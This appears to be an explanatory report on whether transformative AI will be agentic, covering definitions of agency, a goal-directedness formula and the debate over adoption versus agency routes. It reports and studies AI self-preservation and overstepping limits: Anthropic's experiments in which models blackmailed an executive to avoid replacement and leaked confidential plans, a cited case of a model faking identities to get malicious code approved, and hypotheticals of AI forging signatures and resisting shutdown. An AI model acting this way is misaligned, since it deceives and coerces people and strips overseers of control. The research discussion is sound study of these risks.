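# Will transformative AI be agentic, and what would agency change about how it transforms society?

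## The question and its two parts

Transformative AI is AI that changes society on a scale comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Writers disagree about what kind of system would do that. Some expect a very capable technology that, like electricity, changes the world through the combined decisions of the firms, governments and households that adopt it because it is useful. Others expect AI agents. An agent, roughly, is a system that uses a model of the world to predict the effects of its actions, and chooses actions for their expected effect on some goal. Part of the change might then come from what the agents do, whether or not anyone decided to use them for it.

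### One capability in three forms

One capability an AI system might have is designing and running a supply chain better than any firm can. A system with this capability can forecast demand for winter coats in forty cities, pick the factories, decide how much stock each warehouse holds, and rework the whole plan overnight when a port closes.

It could be a program that answers managers' questions. A manager asks what to do about the port, the program returns a plan with its likely cost, and people decide whether to place the orders. It could also be a product that runs the chain. The firm tells it to keep the shops in stock within a budget, and it places the orders, books the ships and pays the invoices without asking about each one. The product has an assigned goal, meaning one that a developer, operator or user gave it.

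Or it could come as a system that extends its control over the supply chain for a goal no one gave it. Such a system might sign ten-year contracts that nobody asked for, move the stock records to servers the managers can't reach, buy the one haulier that could have replaced it, and carry on after the managers told it to stop. A system's own goal is one that guides its behaviour although no one assigned it, and that persists across tasks or against instructions.

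The logistical skill is the same throughout, but how much people approve along the way and where the goal comes from both vary, and one can change without the other. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, places AI systems on two similar axes: how far a system acts on a set of preferences, and how much say people keep in what it does. The guide treats the two as rough substitutes, since the more people direct a machine, the less it has to direct itself. An exception is an AI that reads scientific papers and writes popular science books all day, unsupervised and without aiming at any particular result. The supply-chain equivalent would be a script that hardly has a goal and reorders coats, without anyone's approval, whenever a shelf drops below twenty.

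According to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a program that only answers questions could be an agent, but one that writes an excellent business plan on request is not an agent unless it chooses its words to promote an objective of its own. By that standard, a program would be an agent if it recommended a supplier because that supplier's steady deliveries would make the program's own later forecasts come true, even if it never placed an order.

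The first question is whether transformative AI will be agentic, meaning which of these forms an AI capable of transforming society would take. The second is whether agency would change the route by which the transformation happens. On the adoption route, AI transforms society through human decisions to use it. Suppose ten thousand firms buy the product that runs the chain on instruction. The product is plausibly an agent, and the world's logistics might change beyond recognition, but the change happens through ten thousand purchases, and a firm that dislikes the results can cancel. On the agency route, AI systems transform society through what they do in pursuit of goals, without depending on human decisions to use them for that purpose, as with the contracts that nobody asked for. The agency route requires transformative AI to be agentic, but agentic AI could transform society by either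 route, so establishing that it will be agentic does not establish which route the transformation will take.

### What counts as transformative

The usual definition is that of Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, who wrote it for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy as it prepared to make the risks of advanced AI a priority. In its short form it covers any AI that sets off a transition as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger. Since that leaves a lot to judgment, Karnofsky added a longer version with three descriptions, any one of which is enough:

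- AI that can do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- AI that can perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
- A technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself becomes the main driver of the transition.

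Neither version strictly implies the other, and neither mentions agency. Karnofsky defines transformative AI by its impact on the world and leaves open how closely it resembles a human mind. A system could qualify by speeding up a few important sciences while remaining weak at most other things. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Transformative AI* contrasts the term with "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence", which refer to what a system can do rather than to its effects.

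The word "unaided" specifies a level of ability and does not by itself require agency. Karnofsky adds that systems able to do research alone might well achieve more by working with human scientists. The claim that any system with this ability would have to be an agent is a contested claim about AI and does not follow from the definition. One could argue for it on the grounds that nobody can do the whole of a scientist's job without choosing experiments for what they will reveal.

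Carlsmith notes in a footnote that a level of AI progress that disempowered all humans would also count as transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense. He adds that disempowerment does not require any particular rate of economic growth. The definition therefore covers both a world in which firms install better and better software until little of the old economy remains and one in which a system takes over the supply chains and cannot be stopped. A prediction of "transformative AI by 2040" could refer to either.

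Writers also differ on how large a change must be to count as transformative. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* found that some use the term for changes on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine, and others only for something like the agricultural or industrial revolution. Open Philanthropy published a note to stress that it meant the larger sense, well beyond what people usually mean by transformative technologies or a "fourth industrial revolution". This ambiguity can make forecasts misleading. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use the smaller sense, calling electricity and the internet transformative. They forecast that AI's transformative effects will take decades. Because their bar is lower than Karnofsky's, this is if anything a stronger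 claim about slowness.

### Language models, reinforcement learning and AI agents

Most of the systems now in dispute are built around a language model. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that developers train on a vast amount of human writing to predict the next fragment of text. It produces an answer by predicting one fragment, adding it to the text so far, and predicting again. This procedure doesn't obviously require a goal, but it doesn't rule one out. Carlsmith writes that one can imagine a system like GPT-3, an early large language model, doing something like planning as it generates text, and that it would not necessarily be possible to tell from the text whether it is.

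Reinforcement learning adds training on results. Developers give the model a task, let it make many attempts, score each one, and adjust the model's numbers to make whatever led to high scores more likely. For a supply-chain model, the task might be a simulated year of trading, and the score might be the profit at the end. Training on prediction pulls a model towards text that a person would plausibly have written, but reinforcement learning can also teach it high-scoring moves that no person would have thought to write down.

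An AI agent of the kind companies sell is a model with tools, memory and permission to take many steps on a task without approval for each one. An ordinary program gives the model the task and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a company's ordering system. The model's output specifies which tool to use and how. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input. This loop repeats until the model returns a final answer or reaches a limit on time or cost. The same model without the loop and the tools is a chatbot.

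Scientific American's *AI Agents with More Autonomy Than Chatbots Are Coming* described early commercial agents around the turn of 2025. In October 2024, the AI company Anthropic had released a test feature that let its Claude model move a cursor and click buttons based on screenshots, and a demonstration video showed Claude filling in a fictional vendor-request form. Silvio Savarese, chief scientist for AI research at the software company Salesforce, told the magazine that an agent must be able to adapt to the unexpected, for example by trying another airline if the best flight is full. But the computer scientist Stuart Russell pointed out in the same article that AI researchers have for decades viewed all their systems as agents, even the very simple ones.

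So the word "agent" has two meanings. As a product name, it describes what someone has connected a model to and what they allow it to do. In the stricter sense, it describes how a system chooses its actions. A product that keeps a supply chain running through strikes and storms is a good candidate for agency in the stricter sense too, but the product's name doesn't establish that, much less that the system has a goal of its own.

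### A short history of the dispute

People were arguing about whether advanced AI would be agentic before companies sold AI agents. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, written while he was at the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected that the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, assumed that such AI would be an agent with something to maximise. He thought the default should be a tool like Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it, whereas an agent would work out the best action and execute it. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) sorted advanced AI into oracles, which only answer questions; genies, which carry out a command and wait for the next; sovereigns, which act on their own towards possibly long-range objectives; and tools, which need not be agents at all. *Superintelligence 15* says that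 these differ little in ultimate capability, since each could more or less emulate the others, and that the line between a genie and a sovereign is fine. A sovereign may also pursue a goal that people gave it, so it is not quite the same as the supply-chain system with a goal of its own. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed that general intelligence might arrive as a comprehensive range of AI services, including the service of developing new services, with agents as one class of product among others. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor shifted attention from how AI systems work to how societies take them up. By 2026 companies were routinely selling agents, and some agents had overstepped the limits that their developers had set. These incidents added new evidence to the argument but did not end it. In May of that year the journalist Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking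 Beneath the AI Debate*, still presented "Is artificial intelligence normal?" as the fundamental question.

### The main positions

One camp expects transformative AI to be agentic, for reasons that do not all depend on anyone wanting it to be. AI Impacts' *Will advanced AI be agentic?* lists two: training may produce goal-directed systems that nobody meant to build, and systems that are somewhat goal-directed may become more so over time. Carlsmith adds a commercial reason, which is that many of the tasks people want done seem to require planning or benefit from it. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* also takes this side, against Karnofsky's case for tool AI.

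The other camp holds that agents are optional. Drexler does not consider them a natural or necessary engine of progress. Karnofsky observed in a 2012 post that in most software, calculating the best action is separable from acting on it, so programmers can leave the second step to people.

Carlsmith is hard to place in either camp. He notes that translating languages or classifying proteins does not seem to need planning, that specialised systems may need less of it, and that the dangers of agents might lead developers to build something else. He sees several pressures towards building highly capable agents that understand power, but allows that such agents might not turn out to be important.

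Views on the route divide differently. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform society through adoption. They distinguish AI methods, the applications people build from them, and the spread of those applications through society, and argue that each has its own speed limit. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and reject the idea that AI is an agent in determining its own future. Carlsmith makes the case for taking the agency route seriously. In his scenario, by 2070 it becomes feasible to build capable planning systems that understand power, people have strong incentives to build them, some of these systems seek power in ways nobody intended, and the problem grows until humanity permanently loses control. In April 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe by this path at about 5 per cent, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 per cent.

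These forecasts conflict less than they seem to. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome and decline to give probabilities, while Carlsmith estimates the probability of an outcome he considers unlikely. Someone could consistently expect slow adoption as the most probable course and still give Carlsmith's catastrophe a 10% chance. The main disagreement is about control. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep it without any technical breakthrough, while Carlsmith thinks people might lose it to systems that work against their efforts to get it back.

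Someone can accept that change will be gradual without viewing AI as a tool. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, grants that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe the dispute as a clash of worldviews, each of which can seem tautological to the people who hold it. They also found it strange that interest in their essay surged after the release of GPT-5, an OpenAI model that disappointed many people, because one product update shouldn't change anyone's mind about the whole trajectory of AI. Presumably, one alarming incident shouldn't change anyone's mind about it either.

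## What makes a system an agent

An agent is, roughly, a system that chooses actions for their expected effect on a goal. A person planning a trip is clearly an agent and a falling rock is clearly not, but this definition doesn't settle whether a thermostat has a goal, or whether a company is itself an agent, in addition to the people who work for it. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several stricter definitions, which classify some of the systems most important to this report differently.

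### Beliefs, goals and plans

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting something's behaviour by supposing that it has certain beliefs and desires, then working out what a rational agent with them would do. If the predictions are reliable, Dennett counts the thing as an intentional system, and nobody has to find the beliefs and desires inside it first. He didn't want this to make everything an agent. We can predict a lectern's behaviour by supposing that it wants to stay where it is, but we learn nothing new by doing so. A thermostat is a more borderline case. We can predict its behaviour quite well by supposing that it wants the room at 20 degrees, but we can also predict it from the wiring, and only the wiring explains what happens when the thermostat breaks.

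The stance is convenient for AI because one can use it without first settling whether machines have minds. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, adopts it for roughly this reason, and describes AI systems as agents to the extent that they adapt their actions as if they had beliefs and goals. The drawback is that one has to guess the system's goal, which is easy for a chess program, but the goal of a large neural network is often what one wanted to find out.

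The philosopher Christian List defines an agent by what it contains. On his definition, as summarised in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026), an agent has representational states, which encode how things are, and motivational states, which encode how it would like them to be. It can also act on its environment on the basis of both. A warehouse ledger represents how many coats are in stock but has no preference about the number, so it is not an agent. List takes the agency of firms, courts and states to be real, because social scientists cannot make sense of what these bodies do without treating them as goal-directed. List's conditions are not very demanding, since even a thermostat arguably meets them with a temperature reading, a set point and a switch.

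Carlsmith sets a stricter requirement, "agentic planning", which means making and executing plans, in pursuit of objectives, based on models of the world. His standard example is a person working out the safest way to cut down a tree and then cutting it down. The system needn't contain an explicit planning procedure, but it must act enough like a planner that we can predict what it does by assuming it plans. Thermostats don't qualify, and neither do forest fires, which spread quite robustly towards a particular outcome without any model of it. AlphaZero and MuZero, which plan their moves in board games, do qualify. Carlsmith is unsure about AlphaStar, which carries out long and flexible strategies in the video game StarCraft, because it might do so without representing the long-term consequences of its moves.

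He also lists many things he does not assume, including that an agentic planner plans all the time, has simple or long-term objectives, or maximises expected utility (the standard formal ideal of consistent choice).

In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo broke goal-directedness into six traits, each a matter of degree:

- Self-awareness: the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
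- Planning: it considers many possible courses of action, including long ones.
- Consequentialism: it chooses between them by how good their outcomes would be.
- Scale: effects that are far away or far in the future make a difference to its choices.
- Coherence: its parts all work towards the plan that it judges best.
- Flexibility: it changes the plan when circumstances change.

A calculator has none of these traits. A satnav that reroutes drivers around a traffic jam is slightly consequentialist, and a company whose departments sabotage each other is not very coherent. A very good model of physics might lack self-awareness because it does not represent itself as part of the world. A system can have some of these traits without the others, so there are many ways of being only partly an agent.

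### The causal test

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) sets a lower bar for agency than Ngo does. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, meaning its rule for what to do in each situation, if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be no different if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would probably set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

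In their worked example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise, and the floor is icy, so the mouse slides the opposite way from its choice 25% of the time. Choosing right gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), against 30% for choosing left. If an experimenter instead puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time and gives the mouse enough trials to notice, a mouse that wants cheese switches to choosing left. It should also switch if the cheese stays mostly on the right but the ice gets slippery enough to usually reverse the mouse's choice. By changing one mechanism at a time and recording which changes alter the mouse's policy, the experimenter can work out, under suitable assumptions, which variable is a decision and which outcome the decision serves.

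Whether a system counts as an agent can depend on where we draw its boundary. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone fails the test. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes. Kenton and colleagues treat most reinforcement learning systems the same way, because the training process adapts to a change in the environment but the trained policy is frozen and generally doesn't.

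Language models are a less clear case. Their weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are also frozen after training, but they respond to whatever is in their input. If a model reads that a command now deletes files instead of copying them, it may stop using the command. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) builds its own definition on the causal test. It calls this kind of change contextual adaptation and puts it on the lowest of three levels. It seems reasonable to count this adaptation, since the test concerns whether behaviour changes, regardless of which part of the system changes it.

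The test can also reveal an aim that designers thought they had removed. One proposal for safer recommendation systems was to reward them for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for actual clicks, so that they would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that such a model is usually trained on past click data. If people reacted differently to recommended content, that data would differ, which would change the predicted clicks and therefore the system's policy. So the system may still be influencing its users in a goal-directed way.

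### Putting a number on goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a formula. They measure how much better one can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random. They call the result maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

MEG(π, U) = max_q E_π [ Σ ( log q(D | S) − log (1/n) ) ]

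- π is the system's actual policy, expressed as the probability of each action in each situation.
- U is the goal under test. It assigns a number to each outcome.
- D is a decision, S is what the system observes when making it, and n is the number of actions available.
- q is a hypothetical policy for something that pursues U. For every level of success that is possible at U, the candidates include the most random policy that achieves that level. This assumes as little as possible beyond the goal itself, and it allows for clumsy agents as well as perfect ones.
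- log q(D | S) is the score for predicting the decision with q, and log (1/n) is the score for guessing. Scores closer to zero are better.
- Σ adds up the differences over all the decisions, E_π averages them over what the system really does, and max_q selects the candidate that predicts best.

In the simplest case, a mouse can go left or right, and it sees which side the cheese is on. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best candidate q also goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Its average score, using natural logarithms, is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or about −0.50. Guessing at random scores log ½, or about −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, about 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has a MEG of about 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

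A mouse that always turns left is just as predictable, but it scores zero for the goal of getting cheese. It finds the cheese only half the time, so assuming that it wants cheese doesn't help predict where it will go. A mouse that runs away from the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, the same as one that runs toward it 80% of the time, because avoiding the cheese that often is as unlikely to happen by chance as finding it that often.

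Under this formula, doubling all the rewards doesn't change the score, and a system always scores zero for an outcome it cannot affect. Ten two-way choices can give up to 6.9, so a high score on a long task doesn't mean the same as a high score on a short one. MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence that a policy is goal-directed rather than random. In an experiment on a small grid with a cliff and a gusty wind, they made a good policy act randomly more and more often, and its score fell towards zero. In another, they enlarged the target area, and the best policy's score for the official goal also fell, because hitting a large target is weaker evidence of having aimed at it.

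The most serious limitation is that somebody has to choose which outcomes to test. The mouse that always turns left gets the full 0.69 if the goal is "going left", and any system without randomness looks perfectly goal-directed if its own actions can count as the goal. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues think that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would reveal little. A system with a low score may still be pursuing something that nobody thought to measure. The score can also change when the system moves to new situations.

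Examining a system's internal workings might eventually be a better way to judge how agentic it is than observing its behaviour, though the methods are immature. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes intervening on systems to distinguish those that merely appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store and stabilise them. A later section examines the evidence on whether today's models score highly on any such measure.

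### Six systems compared

The table applies the definitions to six systems. The coding agent is the kind sold in 2026, which takes an instruction, edits a program, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again. Some of the entries are judgments from Carlsmith or from Kenton and colleagues. For the rest, this report applies the definitions itself, and a few could reasonably be answered differently.

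| System | Intentional stance | List's three conditions | Agentic planning | Causal test | Ngo's six traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Adds little to knowing the wiring | Arguably met | No | No, unless one includes its designers | Almost none |
| Chess engine | Works well | Met, within the game | Yes | Depends on whether it can take in new rules | Strong planning, no self-awareness, tiny scale |
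| Chatbot | Often works | Disputed | Unclear | Partly, within a conversation | Uneven, mostly weak |
| 2026 coding agent | Works well | Plausibly met | Probably | Yes, within a task | Planning and flexibility, usually narrow scale |
| Company | Works well | Met | Yes | Yes | Large scale, imperfect coherence |
| Market | Adds little to supply and demand | Not met | No | Arguably, as a whole | Flexible, but with no plan |

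Two chess engines could play equally well and still get different results on the causal test. One searches through possible moves using a list of the rules, so if a programmer changes the list to make knights move like bishops, it immediately starts choosing different moves. The other relies on habits learned in training and would need retraining to adapt to the new rule. A record of games played under the normal rules may therefore not show which engine passes the test.

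The chatbot is the most disputed entry. Miehling and colleagues rate language models a step below self-driving cars, because a language model associates prompts with responses, while a self-driving car models how steering and braking will change its position. Their 2025 rating may be too low for models that developers have since trained on the results of long tasks. Ward writes that a language model may also change its behaviour for arbitrary reasons, such as an irrelevant feature of the prompt, which would make it less coherent. Game-playing systems, by contrast, adapt well towards a goal, but only within the game.

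Companies are agents by most of these definitions, but some philosophers think they are agents only figuratively. Fourie describes a long dispute between Peter French and Manuel Velasquez. French argued that a corporation's organisational chart and decision rules turn the intentions of many people into a decision of the corporation itself. Velasquez replied that actions always originate with the members, and that a corporation has intentions only in an "as-if" sense. Someone who sides with Velasquez could still use the intentional stance, which only requires treating the corporation as if it had intentions.

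A market has no chart or decision rules of that kind, and nobody in it plans the price of coats. Yet if shoppers start reacting differently to prices, prices move as if the market were trying to match supply with demand. Whether the market passes the causal test depends on whether one models it as a single system or as thousands of traders. Kenton and colleagues face the same choice with a common design in reinforcement learning, in which one component picks actions and another estimates how good they are. A detailed model treats the two as separate agents with different goals, and a coarser model treats them as one agent. Both models are accurate. Large groups of AI systems that trade with or delegate to each other can also be modeled either way. Miehling and colleagues argue that such a group can have more agency than any of its members.

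Markets have also changed societies enormously without planning anything, so a process can transform a society without being an agent in Carlsmith's sense.

### Agency, intelligence, autonomy and consciousness

Agency and intelligence overlap, because being good at planning contributes to both, but they are not the same. A program that classifies proteins better than any biologist may not plan at all. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, plans very well but models only the board. Carlsmith would say it lacks strategic awareness, meaning a model of the world good enough to work out what would happen if it had more computing power or stopped people from turning it off. He treats this awareness as separate from agency because a system could have agency without it, and such a system could not work out that power would be useful.

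Agency also differs from autonomy, meaning how much a system does without human approval. A thermostat can run for years without human approval. A chess engine that suggests moves to a human player chooses them for their effect on the game, but the player decides whether to make them. Miehling and colleagues use "autonomy" somewhat differently. They distinguish autonomy in means, where a system works out for itself how to reach a goal, from autonomy in ends, where it also sets the goal. Their definition of agency requires only autonomy in means, so it leaves open whether an AI system's goals are its own.

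None of the definitions in the table requires consciousness. Enactivism, a stricter tradition in philosophy and biology, bases agency on how living things maintain themselves. In its best-known formulation, as Fourie reports it, an agent must set its own boundary with its surroundings, have standards of success that come from what it needs to survive, and actively regulate its exchanges with the environment. Barandiaran and Almendros applied these conditions to large language models in 2025 and concluded that they are not agents. They may well be right in that sense of the word. But a system that fails all three conditions could still plan an entire supply chain, and that ability matters more to how AI will transform society.

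### Whether agency is one property

With so many definitions, one might conclude that "agency" doesn't name a single property. On this view, the word is a convenient summary of other facts, such as how a system processes information, whether it models itself, and how consistently it acts. It works well for people because these things usually occur together in them. In AI systems they may not, and then using the word can lead to bad inferences. For example, someone might notice that a system is somewhat goal-directed, call it an agent, and then assume without evidence that it is an imperfect version of an ideal agent that ruthlessly maximises one thing. Carlsmith shares some of this worry, and names muddy abstractions in this area as one of the most likely ways for arguments like his to mislead.

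The reply is that an argument about agents needs only the traits it uses. Carlsmith's argument that AI systems might seek power uses planning, objectives and a model of the world that includes the usefulness of power. It doesn't depend on whether these traits form a natural category, or whether a thermostat belongs in it. This seems right, but it works only if the evidence shows the same traits that the conclusion relies on. Showing that a coding agent passes the causal test does not show that it has goals beyond the task, so it can't support a conclusion that depends on scale.

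Recent writers mostly now break agency into several dimensions instead of asking whether or not a system is an agent. According to Fourie, Leonard Dung uses five dimensions (goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality), while Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, in a 2026 article in *Nature*, profile each system by its autonomy, efficacy, generality and goal complexity. Systems with different profiles would then need different kinds of oversight.

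Fourie's own typology, from August 2026, divides agency by type instead of by degree. Agency can be moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which makes eight combinations. Fourie classes three as conventional, such as the legal agency of a corporation, and three as contested, such as the moral responsibility of a whole nation for its past crimes. The remaining two, the legal and moral agency of a non-human individual, are classed as controversial, and a single AI system would fall into these categories.

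Fourie's reasons for the typology are partly practical. Fourie cites a UK AI Security Institute report that Anthropic's Mythos 5 model created fake identities during a cybersecurity test and tried to manipulate a software maintainer into approving malicious code. Fourie suggests that if nobody can trace such conduct to a particular human decision, the law might one day recognise some capable AI systems as legal agents, while also holding their developers and owners responsible. Legal agency is the ability to create, change or end rights and duties, and it doesn't require the inner motives that moral agency does.

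Legal agency is a poor guide to what a system will do. A shell company with no staff can own property and be party to a lawsuit, even though it does no planning. A coding agent may plan for hours but cannot sign a contract in its own name.

### The traits that bear on the route

The traits that most affect whether AI would transform society by the adoption route or the agency route are a long horizon, a broad scale, and action without approval. Ngo's "scale" covers the first two, but a system can have one without the other.

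A system has a long horizon if effects in the distant future influence what it does now. A chess engine's horizon is the end of the game, and a coding agent's is usually the end of the task. A system whose only goal is for the shops to have coats this week has little reason to sign a ten-year contract or to keep itself running until next winter. Evaluators may be able to detect a long horizon early. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, it must score at least as high on goal-directedness for some goal about tomorrow as for its goal about next week. An evaluator might therefore find the evidence without waiting a week.

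Breadth of scale is how much of the world a system takes into account when it makes choices. If ten million copies of a coding agent each repair one program, the total effect may be huge, but each copy considers only its own program, and the total depends on how many people decided to use the agent. A single system that plans for an entire industry could cause a change of the same size on purpose.

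None of the definitions requires a system to act without approval. Whether it does depends on the permissions people give it and whether it keeps to them. When a manager reads each order and can refuse it, a person still decides what happens, however capable the system that proposed the order. But human control also varies in degree, and a manager who clicks "approve" on four hundred orders a day exercises little of it.

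## Whether an AI system's goals are its own

A manager who approves orders without reading them is trusting the system to pursue the firm's goal in ways the firm would accept. That trust can go wrong in several ways, and people who argue about whether AI "has goals of its own" often have different ones in mind. Suppose a firm tells a system to keep its shops stocked with winter coats:

- It may pursue the assigned goal as intended, and order coats within its budget.
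- It may pursue the assigned goal by means that nobody approved. The budget runs out in November, so it forges a manager's signature to release more money.
- It may have acquired a goal in training that nobody assigned. Its developers trained it on simulated years of trading in which a shutdown ended the scoring, and it now avoids shutdown even when that does nothing for coat sales.
- It may originate a goal on reflection. It considers what coats are for, concludes that it ought to clothe people who can't afford them, and redirects the lorries.

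The acquired goal and the originated goal are the system's own if they carry over to other tasks or persist after the system is ordered to stop. Nobody assigned the aim of getting the signature either, but that aim lasts only while the signature helps to stock the shops.

Which of these counts as acting willfully depends on what "willfully" means. In law, a willful act is roughly a deliberate one. A clerk who forges a signature for the firm's benefit acts willfully even though the firm set the goal. By that standard, an AI system also acts willfully if it registers that nobody approved the forgery and forges the signature anyway. Having a will of its own requires more, at least an acquired goal. Only someone who thinks a will must include goals that its owner has examined and endorsed would insist that the system originate its goals.

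### The argument from goal origination

An essay in the online magazine Social Europe argues that current AI agents have no real agency. Fernandez Macias (2026) makes much the same case in a working paper on automation for the European Commission, which divides human labour into an operational part, carrying out tasks that someone has specified, and an agentic part, which includes judgement and adaptation. Machines can take over only the operational part, on this view, and the agency that AI seems to have is simulated. The argument has roughly four steps:

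1. Agency is the capacity to originate one's own goals.
2. Anything with this capacity could refuse a task because of its own values or interests.
3. AI agents have no values or interests that could conflict with the goals people assign them.
4. So AI agents cannot refuse in this sense, and they are instruments, however sophisticated.

The definition in step 1 is stricter than most that philosophers and AI researchers use, and it may exclude people. If originating a goal means creating it from nothing, nobody does it. People don't decide to dislike pain or to love their children. They get goals like these from evolution and upbringing, and they use values they already have to reflect on what else to pursue. Someone who leaves banking to become a nurse may do so because she cares about being useful. If she keeps asking why she cares about that, she will eventually reach something she didn't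 choose.

A defender could say that origination only means revising one's goals. The nurse weighed two things she cared about and let one override the other, which a system that orders coats presumably never does. This requirement is more plausible, but a system can meet it to a greater or lesser degree. It also makes step 3 an empirical claim about how AI systems behave when their trained values conflict with their instructions. A defender could also point out that evolution is unplanned, whereas developers choose what to reward. But by rewarding profit in a simulation, a developer does not choose every goal the system ends up with.

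The New Atlantis' *B.S. Jobs and the Coming Crisis of Meaning* takes a milder view. It describes an AI agent as a "secondary agent" that acts on its own to achieve its user's goals, much like a person in a bureaucracy. A tax clerk didn't decide that there should be taxes, but few people would say the clerk has no agency.

The refusal test in step 2 is circular. A cash machine refuses a wrong PIN, so a refusal can indicate agency only if it comes from the system's own values, and whether the system has any is what the test was supposed to establish. Obedience doesn't settle the question either. The Social Europe article answers the objection that people also carry out absurd orders by saying that what matters is whether one *can* refuse. A person who obeys a bad order has to overcome something, such as their judgement or discomfort, whereas an AI system has nothing to overcome. That may be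 true, but it doesn't follow from the system's obedience, since an obedient person might look the same from the outside.

Current models regularly refuse requests, and often cite values when they do. Developers trained those values into them, but people also learn values from parents and teachers, so the training alone may not show that the values aren't the models' own.

Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that people stay in charge of what happens, and the Social Europe essay doesn't claim that it does. The essay compares current agents to Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligence that is told to make paperclips and uses up all the matter on Earth to do so. The author holds that this machine has no agency but is extremely dangerous. The machine would also be enough for the agency route, because somebody asked for paperclips but nobody decided to dismantle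 the planet.

Whether a goal is the system's own matters more for whether people can stop the system. A system that forges signatures to stock a firm's shops should stop when the firm cancels the task, if it treats the cancellation as the end of its goal rather than as another obstacle. A system that has acquired the goal of staying switched on has no such reason to stop.

### Anthropic's blackmail experiments

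In June 2025 Anthropic published a set of experiments on what it called agentic misalignment. *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib 2025) reports that the researchers had 16 models from several developers handle a fictional company's email. In the best-known scenario, the model's instructions included the goal of promoting American industrial competitiveness. The emails revealed that an executive called Kyle planned to replace the model and was having an affair. In some versions, other emails showed that colleagues had already tried and failed to change Kyle's mind. Five leading models from five companies blackmailed him in 79% to 96% of runs.

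The researchers also tested each of the two pressures, a conflict over goals and a threat of replacement, on its own. The table's figures for Claude Opus 4 come from Salib and from Inspect Evals' *Agentic Misalignment*, a public version of the test. Its maintainers reran three of the conditions ten times each. The figures for the smaller models come from *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters*, with 100 runs per condition.

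| Condition | Claude Opus 4, original | Claude Opus 4, rerun | Gemma 3 12B | Ministral 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal conflict and threat | 96% | 90% | 28% | 18% | 3% |
| Threat of replacement only | 86% | 80% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Goal conflict only | 57% (leaking) | 100% (leaking) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Neither | 0% | not run | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The goal-conflict figures for Claude Opus 4 measure how often it leaked confidential plans to a competitor whose aims matched its assigned goal, so they aren't strictly comparable with its blackmail rates. Salib reports that the researchers told the models they would not be punished or replaced for refusing. All 16 models leaked, at rates from 4% to 100%. When there was neither a goal conflict nor a threat of replacement, the only misconduct was one leak by Llama 4 Maverick in a hundred samples.

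A model leaking information under a goal conflict is a clear example of an AI using unapproved means to pursue an assigned goal. The model got the goal from its instructions, and the company then changed direction. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes the agents in these experiments as often defending their earlier deployment goal against the company and their possible replacements.

The threat-only condition is better evidence that a model has a goal of its own, since nobody had asked it to keep itself running. VentureBeat's *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate against executives* describes a variation in which the emails announced a better-performing replacement with the same objectives, which should have served those objectives at least as well. Models blackmailed anyway, and some wrote that self-preservation was critical. But in the reasoning Salib quotes, Claude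 Opus 4 still referred to its task, saying that it could not verify that the new system had the same priorities and could not advance its "mandate" once wiped. Continued operation is useful for almost any goal, and these experiments don't show whether the models sought it for that reason or valued it for its own sake.

The small models blackmailed only under both pressures. In a later study, *From 8B to Frontier*, the larger DeepSeek Chat blackmailed in 24% of runs under a threat alone, compared with 72% in the full scenario. Self-preservation may therefore be enough to motivate blackmail in some models but not others.

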